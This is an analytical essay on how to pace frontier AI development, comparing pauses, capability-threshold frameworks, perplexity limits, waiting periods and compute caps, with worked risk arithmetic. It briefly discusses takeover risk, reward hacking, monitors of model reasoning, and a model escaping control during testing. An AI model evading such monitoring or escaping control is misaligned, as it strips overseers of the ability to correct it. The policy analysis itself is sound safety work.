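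Paul Christiano also wants a pause that ends when certain conditions are met, but he is more specific about the first condition. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports that Christiano wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their research secrets and their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, was speaking as a private citizen. He sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he puts the chance of disaster at 50% if people press ahead as fast as they can.

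Christiano puts security first because theft could make it impossible to slow down later. If China stole a model while AI was rapidly improving itself, American companies might feel unable to stop even if they saw their own systems going wrong. Suppose a one-year pause near the end of development would lower the risk by 10 percentage points, but only if no rival had stolen the model. With a 40% chance of theft, that pause would lower the risk by 6 points on average. If developers used an earlier pause to improve security and cut the chance of theft to 10%, the later pause would lower the risk by 9 points on average. The earlier pause would therefore lower the risk by 3 points, even if no one used it for alignment research.

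Christiano thinks fixing reward hacking and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models. But he doesn't give any single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Several approaches together could do better, as long as they don't all depend on the same mistaken assumption.

Patel summarizes the remaining hope as AI systems finding a solution during the intelligence explosion, the period in which they rapidly improve one another. Before the explosion began, people would need systems honest enough to trust with that search. This resembles the handoff in Greenblatt's Plan C. Those earlier months would be especially important because people may have little chance to correct the systems once research moves faster than they can follow.

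### Arguments that delay does harm or buys little

Amodei opposes stopping or pausing AI altogether, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes that people can build it safely. If those states would take less care, their building it first would also increase existential risk. Suppose a careful developer faces a 50% risk and a careless rival a 70% risk. A four-month delay that lowers the careful developer's risk to 46.8% would increase the overall risk if it gave the rival more than about a 14% chance of getting there first, assuming the rival becomes no safer in the meantime.

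A different objection is that AI development might never properly restart after a pause. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that Moore's law (the long-run improvement of computer chips) and rapidly growing investment drive AI progress. Investment depends on momentum and market sentiment, so wolajacy thinks a pause would probably cause an AI winter, a long period of reduced funding and interest. The post describes a future without superintelligence as worse than even a moderate existential risk and suggests that humanity may never have a better chance to build superintelligence.

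However, wolajacy also says that Moore's law would continue after the investors had left. Superintelligence would then still arrive, but later, unless civilisation stopped making progress. For someone concerned only with existential risk, a long, unplanned slowdown could even help, as long as some safety research survived the loss of funding.

Katja Grace, a researcher on AI risk, thinks a stop to AI development is unlikely to last for an extremely long time. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) compares people who worry about this to a burning man who refuses to let anyone put out the fire in case he can never get warm again. She thinks people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. She also considers the harm from overregulating AI tiny compared with that from failing to stop dangerous systems.

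How low the chance needs to be depends on the risk of going ahead. By Ord's broad definition, a permanent stop could itself be an existential catastrophe if it cost humanity most of its potential. Suppose, generously to wolajacy, that it would be as bad as an AI takeover. Let q be the chance that a delay turns into a permanent stop, r the risk without the delay and r′ the risk with it. The delay is worthwhile only if:

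(1 − q) · (1 − r′) > 1 − r

A four-month delay that lowers a 50% risk to 46.8% passes this test if q is below about 6%. If the same delay lowers a 10% risk by the same proportion, q has to be below 0.7%. Someone with a moderate estimate of the risk therefore has much more reason to fear a permanent stop than someone who accepts Christiano's 50%. A long slowdown that takes the risk from 50% to 7% is worthwhile even with a 45% chance that it never ends. A four-month delay seems very unlikely to end AI development for good by itself, though a pause of many years might do lasting damage to the industry.

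Delay might also do little to lower the risk if dangerous AI is still a long way off. Patel (2026) reports on a discussion between Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Ege Erdil in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil sees about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo sees a more than 50% chance. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Both still think that society needs a sensible plan, and that the difference between their probabilities isn't huge.

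Under the log-uniform model, they seem to be right about the size of the difference. Suppose that dangerous AI arrives in either two years or fourteen, and that all the time until then can be used for preparation. A four-month delay lowers the risk by 2.2 points if AI arrives in two years and by 0.3 points if it arrives in fourteen. The expected reduction is about 1.3 points for someone who gives the earlier date a 50% chance, and about 0.7 points for someone who gives it 20%.

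Erdil and Kokotajlo also disagree about how well future AIs would treat people once they far outnumbered and outthought us, and about how relevant it is that current AIs mostly seem nice. That disagreement could matter much more, because a delay is worth nine times as much if poor preparation leads to catastrophe 90% of the time as it is if the figure is 10%.

A speaker in the same discussion warned that if people paused now, they still wouldn't understand what was at stake. If political support is limited, a public that had accepted one pause without seeing any danger might refuse another when the danger was plain. But an early pause might also give people time to learn about the danger. No such pause has happened, so it is unclear which effect would be stronger.

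### What four months would be worth

Four months is a realistic length to consider. Lifland projects that the waiting periods of 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. The same four months have very different effects depending on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Risk removed by four more months |
|---|---|
| Unknown requirement, one year already in hand | 4.2 points |
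| Unknown requirement, ten years already in hand | 0.5 points |
| A 50% risk that falls steadily at a rate of 0.2 a year | 3.2 points |
| A straight line between Greenblatt's Plans E and A | 2.3 points |
| Bostrom's first scenario, just before a system capable of superintelligence exists | 0.3 points |
| Bostrom's first scenario, just after it exists | 6.2 points |
| A known requirement two years away | Nothing |
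| A known requirement two months away | The whole drop in risk |

The first two rows again use the log-uniform range and assume that falling short makes catastrophe certain. Bostrom's rows start from a risk of 20% and use his illustrative rates of safety progress. The figure in the Greenblatt row is probably too high because it counts the effect of every difference between the two plans as the effect of time.

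Other dangers during the wait reduce these gains. An existential hazard of 0.1% a year adds only about 0.03 points of risk in four months. But if companies kept running systems that carried a 5% yearly risk of catastrophe, the 3.2-point gain from research in the third row would shrink by more than a quarter, to about 2.3 points.

A person can divide their probability among several rows. Suppose someone gives 60% to the 50% risk that falls steadily, 35% to a requirement that is still years away, and 5% to one that is two months away and would lower the risk by 50 percentage points when reached. The four months then lower the risk by about 4.4 percentage points on average, and more than half of that comes from the 5% chance that the requirement is close. Slightly different estimates of that chance can therefore lead people to disagree a good deal about the value of a short delay.

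The zero for a requirement two years away is correct only if no other delays follow the four-month one. Six such delays would add up to two years, and the sixth would bring the whole reduction in risk. A government that judged each delay on its own would see no benefit in the first, refuse it, and never reach the sixth.

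## Should safeguards be triggered by thresholds or slow development now?

Companies and governments that want more preparation time can tie safeguards to a model's capabilities or slow development regardless of them. A threshold rule imposes almost no burden until a model reaches the threshold, while a rule on pace imposes one from the first day, before anyone has shown that a particular model is dangerous.

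### How threshold rules work

The leading AI companies rely mainly on threshold rules. Each sets a threshold for a dangerous ability, tests its models against it, and lists the safeguards it must have ready when a model reaches it.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level for self-improvement if it helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research, or if it keeps producing new generations of models in a fifth of the time they took in 2024. OpenAI must have safeguards ready before it releases a High model, and during development if the model is Critical.

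Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Testers set an alert below each one, so that a model should trigger it before becoming dangerous. Since September 2025, the company has also reviewed safety cases before using models internally on a large scale if they reach certain levels of skill at AI research. A safety case is a structured argument, open to outside review, that a particular system is safe to train or deploy.

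A company can act before its tests give a clear answer. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make weapons of mass destruction, although it had not established that the model would. But competition can weaken a threshold rule. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the policy's promise to stop training unilaterally whenever its safeguards were inadequate, partly because its competitors had made no such promise.

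These rules fit the view that AI becomes dangerous at a capability threshold. They also depend on a test finding the threshold in time and on developers knowing which safeguards would be enough. Safety work might still reduce risk gradually, but under a fixed list of safeguards a company either passes or fails.

The alert has to come early enough for the company to respond. If testing takes one month and building the safeguards takes six, the company needs seven months' warning. When time horizons doubled every seven months, it could set the alert at half the dangerous level. Now that they double every 3.6 months, it has to set the alert at about a quarter. An alert that came early enough in 2025 could therefore come too late in 2026, even if the test and the safeguards were the same.

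The harm from late detection depends on whether the risk builds up over time or comes all at once. If crossing the threshold raises the yearly chance of catastrophe from 1% to 5%, discovering the crossing two months late adds about 0.7 percentage points of risk. If the first model past the threshold has a 50% chance of taking over as soon as the company uses it, testing it after that prevents none of that risk.

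### OpenAI's proposal for evolving limits

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a threshold rule for the whole industry. In *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, but developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each limit.

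Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should use perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text before it is trained to be an assistant, and lower scores are better. A log-perplexity of 0.69, using natural logarithms, means the model is about as uncertain at each step as someone choosing between two equally likely options. Pachocki published OpenAI's own scores to start the process.

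In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he expects further transformative abilities when models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. He doesn't know what those abilities will be, and he expects current ways of checking alignment to become less reliable. Developers would therefore agree not to cross a limit until they reached a definite safety milestone. His example is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

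The time available to reach such a milestone has shrunk. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Crossing a window as wide as Pachocki's would have taken 11 months at the old pace and would take less than seven weeks at the new one. Part of this change might be a measurement artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that Ord raised this concern and that OpenAI admits it had only a small amount of test data.

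Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's own curve and welcoming the idea of shared measures, but giving three reasons not to rely on perplexity alone. First, perplexity does not measure what models learn from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which they practise tasks and receive rewards. Second, developers can change the score by changing how they train and test a model. Third, a limit on perplexity would encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

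Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI models shows how much perplexity can miss:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored higher on the capability index. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly the same perplexity but scored 130, 133 and 140.

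Kaplan would combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Pachocki had also written that limits should use "perplexity and other measurements", so the two companies disagree less than the exchange might suggest. Perplexity scores from different companies are not directly comparable. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces per word, which lowers their perplexity per piece, though researchers can correct for this.

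A more serious problem is that OpenAI has not yet proposed a level for the first limit, anyone to check compliance, or a penalty for crossing it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Even an agreed number would not work like the known threshold in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, where falling short by one chip brought certain disaster. A model that reaches 0.69 instead of 0.70 doesn't thereby cause a catastrophe, so rivals would need inspections and penalties to enforce the agreement.

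### Waiting before a new model helps build the next

Amodei's proposed waiting period is meant to slow development. For 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

Several forecasts of the effects of such rules are now available. All of them come from the AI Futures Project or use its model:

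| Rule | What it delays | Modelled delay |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60 to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60 to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
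| One six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | The intelligence explosion | About a year |

The superintelligence figures come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). Lifland gives the other waiting-period figures and the figure for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. For his 60- to 90-day estimates, he generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. These estimates are medians of wide distributions.

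A 60-day wait doesn't stop research for 60 days. As Gould and Bostock explain, researchers carry on with the best model they may already use, which is only slightly behind the new one. If research goes m times as fast with the new model as with the old one, a wait of L days costs:

L · (1 − 1/m)

Suppose research is twice as fast with the old model as without AI, and three times as fast with the new one. During a 60-day wait, the company does 120 days' worth of unaided research instead of 180. Making up the difference takes 20 days with the new model, so the wait delays the company's research by 20 days.

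| Research speed with the new model, compared with the old | Time lost to one 60-day wait |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 5 days |
| 1.5 times | 20 days |
| 3 times | 40 days |
| 10 times | 54 days |

The delays add up over several generations. With six generations, each making research 1.5 times as fast, 60-day waits would delay progress by 120 days in total and 14-day waits by 28. Häggström gets 84 days for six 14-day waits by assuming that nobody makes any progress during them. These numbers are illustrative, so their closeness to the modelled delays doesn't confirm the modelling, but they show how each wait can delay progress by less than its full length while the total delay is still longer than any single wait.

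The formula also shows why waiting periods suit people who are unsure how fast AI will improve. If new models hardly speed up research, the wait barely delays development. If each model makes research much faster, the same rule causes a much longer delay, and nobody has to decide in advance when the dangerous period begins. Once developers can build a new generation in less time than the waiting period, they have to build it with models several generations old, which slows them proportionally more.

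Much of the extra time therefore comes late. By Lifland's figures, a 60 to 90-day wait adds 1.5 to 3 months between the automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all white-collar work. People would have highly capable systems to study during that period. If Bostrom is right that safety work is most productive then, those months could be worth more than the same number now.

Amodei's wording of the rule also allows companies to use a new model for safety research during the wait. Safety researchers would then have better tools than capabilities researchers for up to three months in each generation. They would have this advantage only if companies can keep the two kinds of work separate.

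The wording also leaves a loophole, because Amodei would apply the wait to models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could release five updates that each make research 10% faster and argue that none is a significant advance. Together, the updates would make research 61% faster without triggering the wait.

### Why six weeks bought three days

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Amodei calls this delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). In Lifland's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

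Both assessments can be right. Anthropic will have the new model roughly six weeks later, but its other research continues with help from existing models, and its rivals don't slow down. When pretraining begins, Anthropic's researchers can use methods they developed during the delay, so they recover most of the lost time.

Counting days also leaves out the delay's main purpose, which was to improve alignment and the protection of the model's weights. If the six weeks of security work cut the chance that somebody steals the new model from 20% to 15%, that could matter far more than three extra days before dangerous capabilities arrive. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post adds that Anthropic moved a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety, which would have increased safety work even without a delay.

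Anthropic's 14-day wait probably slows AI development more if the company keeps doing it. Lifland describes the wait as worthwhile partly as practice. A company that has already kept new models out of its research for two weeks will find it easier to do so for 90 days.

### Caps on computing power

A cap on computing power slows research more directly. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies shift computing power from making AI more capable to serving customers and doing safety research. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year.

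In their example, a company starts with 64% of its computing power on capabilities research and 4% on other research. A cap of 15% would cut the computing power available for capabilities research to less than a quarter of its original amount. If the company bought enough chips to grow its total computing power 2.8-fold each year, it would return to that original amount after about 17 months. A delay of around a year is plausible because research also depends on people and known methods, which the cap would not take away.

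Companies would log every job on their chips, classify it by whether it helped make AI more capable, and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check. Larsen and Dean count any work that improves capabilities, including safety research that also makes models more useful, because otherwise a company could relabel its work. They admit that jobs are hard to classify this way and that they are not confident in any single detail of the plan.

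Part of this system already exists. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company allocates its computing power, how much AI research AI does, and how well people oversee it. Audited disclosures would also help enforce threshold rules and waiting periods, since a company could break any of these rules using unchecked computing power.

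An earlier proposal, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), sets minimums for other uses of computing power instead of a maximum for capabilities research. Companies would use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. To avoid arguments about what counts as safety research, they would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the 25%. A company would then have little reason to hide capabilities work there, because its competitors could read it.

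### How far to trust the modelled delays

Gould and Bostock's forecast of 126 days falls within Lifland's range of 3.5 to 5 months. The forecasts agree partly because both depend on the AI Futures Project's model of how AI speeds up research.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, questions the model's assumption that the step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that matches top experts in nearly every field is one more stage of AI research. People who expect slower progress think this step depends on things such as data from other fields, which take time to collect however fast the research goes. METR's findings at Anthropic concern the automation of AI research, so they can't settle this dispute. If data is the bottleneck, waiting periods would delay broadly capable AI by less, because faster research would not have brought it much closer.

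ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, tests a similar idea by changing how quickly AI learns to judge whether a result has real value and not merely a good score. With the AI Futures Project's faster rate, AI that outperforms top experts arrives in June 2027. With a rate one-sixth as fast, it arrives in February 2029. The 20 months between those dates are longer than the delay from any rule in the table, so uncertainty about when dangerous AI will arrive is much larger than the effect of the policies.

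The policies still matter, because a rule can add four months whether the starting date is 2027 or 2029. But someone planning a safety programme should not count on a modelled delay of 126 days.

### The case against relying on safety cases

Under safety-case-based pacing, a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it, and must halt development if the auditors aren't convinced. Westover thinks this is the wrong way to slow AI now, and would object even if a "magic box" could perfectly identify dangerous deployments.

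A company can create danger without deploying a dangerous model. Its researchers might discover a much better training method, and thieves might then steal it and build a model no auditor has seen. A rule that applies only to deployment would let the company keep making such discoveries until it had to stop. A commenter on Davidmanheim's post makes the same objection to OpenAI's limits, arguing that companies could stay below a limit for months while their methods improved, and that a theft would then probably end the pause.

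Testing models only when a company wants to use them more widely could also reward secrecy. Westover worries that companies would release fewer models and avoid tests in which a model might misbehave, leaving the public with a false sense of security.

His other main objection is that researchers don't know, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement while companies pressed them to approve models, and they might officially approve dangerous ones. But Westover also grants that the process could delay safe models for too long, which might let an adversary build powerful AI first.

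Weak tests can let dangerous models through while holding back safe ones. Suppose 20% of models are dangerous, and auditors reject half of the dangerous models and a fifth of the safe ones. About 14% of the models they approve are then dangerous, and about 62% of the models they reject are safe. If they rejected 95% of dangerous models and only 5% of safe ones, about 1% of approved models would be dangerous. The case for conditional rules therefore becomes much stronger as risk assessment improves.

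Westover would start with rules that need less judgement. The rules could bar companies from using models less than six months old for AI research, or any model made after January 2026. Governments could also limit computing power for AI research to 10% of its level at the end of 2026, or to zero. Meanwhile, researchers would work on risk assessment, companies would improve security, and governments would seek an international agreement.

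Carlsmith's three requirements for safe development help explain why a rule on pace could be easier than a conditional rule. A conditional rule needs good judgement about when to trigger restraint, and then safety progress before the restraint can be lifted. A rule on pace needs only the ability to hold back, although people still have to use the extra time well.

### The case for waiting until the evidence is stronger

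Slowing early may use up a lead that would be more useful later. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers kept going at full speed, a one-year slowdown through computing caps would erase that lead. The United States would then have no time left for a pause when its systems became most dangerous, which is when Bostrom expects a pause to be most useful.

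How much a slowdown shrinks a country's lead depends on why its rivals are catching up. Westover argues that much of China's progress comes from following American work. Lifland and colleagues think a domestic slowdown would slow China too, because its companies would have weaker American models to learn from and worse methods to steal. If half of Chinese developers' progress came from American work, a twelve-month American slowdown would shrink the lead by about six months instead of twelve. Nobody has measured that share, and it will probably fall if American companies improve their security or Chinese ones automate more of their own research.

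Between American companies, the problem is more immediate but easier to solve. A company that slows down alone could lose a lead of a few months to a less careful competitor. A law that applied to all of them would prevent this. OpenAI also wants shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost".

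Conditional rules also give companies better incentives if regulators can measure risk. Lifland and colleagues give the example of a legal limit of 1% existential risk per month, enforced by independent assessors. A company could then advance faster by making its systems safer, perhaps with a training method that is ten times less efficient but easier to monitor. Under a fixed cap on computing power, the same choice would only slow it down.

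They describe a well-run version of this system as ideal, but say that it needs more preparation and is easier for a government to abuse. Their disagreement with Westover's argument, which comes from the same organisation, is mostly about what to do before risk assessment is reliable.

The example limit is also far from safe. A company that ran a 1% risk every month would have an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year and a 21% chance within two. A limit one-tenth as high would still allow a 1.2% risk each year, and assessors would have to distinguish one chance in a thousand from one in a hundred without ever having seen a catastrophe.

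Another argument for continuing for a while is that better models might help companies protect their computers. Westover accepts that it could make sense to reach that stage and then pause to secure the computers. But this works only if nobody steals the models first and the company really does stop. On balance, the case for slowing now looks stronger than the case for relying on future tests, because the tests are weak and nobody has shown that a leading company will stop when its competitors don't. That favours modest rules covering every American company over a long slowdown by one of them.

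### Matching the rule to the risk

The best mix of rules depends on how danger arrives and how safety work reduces it:

| How the risk behaves | Rules that fit | Main way they could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Danger arrives at a level that tests can detect in advance | Capability thresholds with early alerts, plus a wait long enough for testing | The alert comes too late to build safeguards |
| Danger arrives at a level that tests can't detect | Slow down now, improve detection, and stop if it doesn't improve | People resume without learning where the danger is |
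| Each month of safety work reduces the risk a little | A computing cap that moves resources to safety research | Rivals catch up and take less care |
| Safety work is most useful on the most advanced systems | Waiting periods, while keeping as much of the lead as possible | The systems become dangerous before the wait begins |
| Safety requires many years of work | An international halt or long slowdown, with a cap to gain time for negotiation | Negotiations fail and the cap runs out |

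A threshold rule and a waiting period work well together. If testing takes 60 days, a company that immediately uses a new model for research could spend two months building its successor before learning that the model is dangerous. With a 60-day wait, the results would arrive before the model had contributed to the next one. The company would still need to keep the model under strict control during the tests, because a model capable of escaping or attacking other systems could do so even if it wasn't being used for research.

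If safety requires many years, none of the modelled delays is long enough by itself. Larsen and Dean think a one-year delay from their cap would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use it to put a more durable policy in place. Lifland would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, his plan is for the United States to resume research as slowly as it could without falling behind, while also trying to slow China. If safety does take many years, a year's delay would be valuable mainly for the agreements governments could reach during it, even if alignment researchers made little progress.
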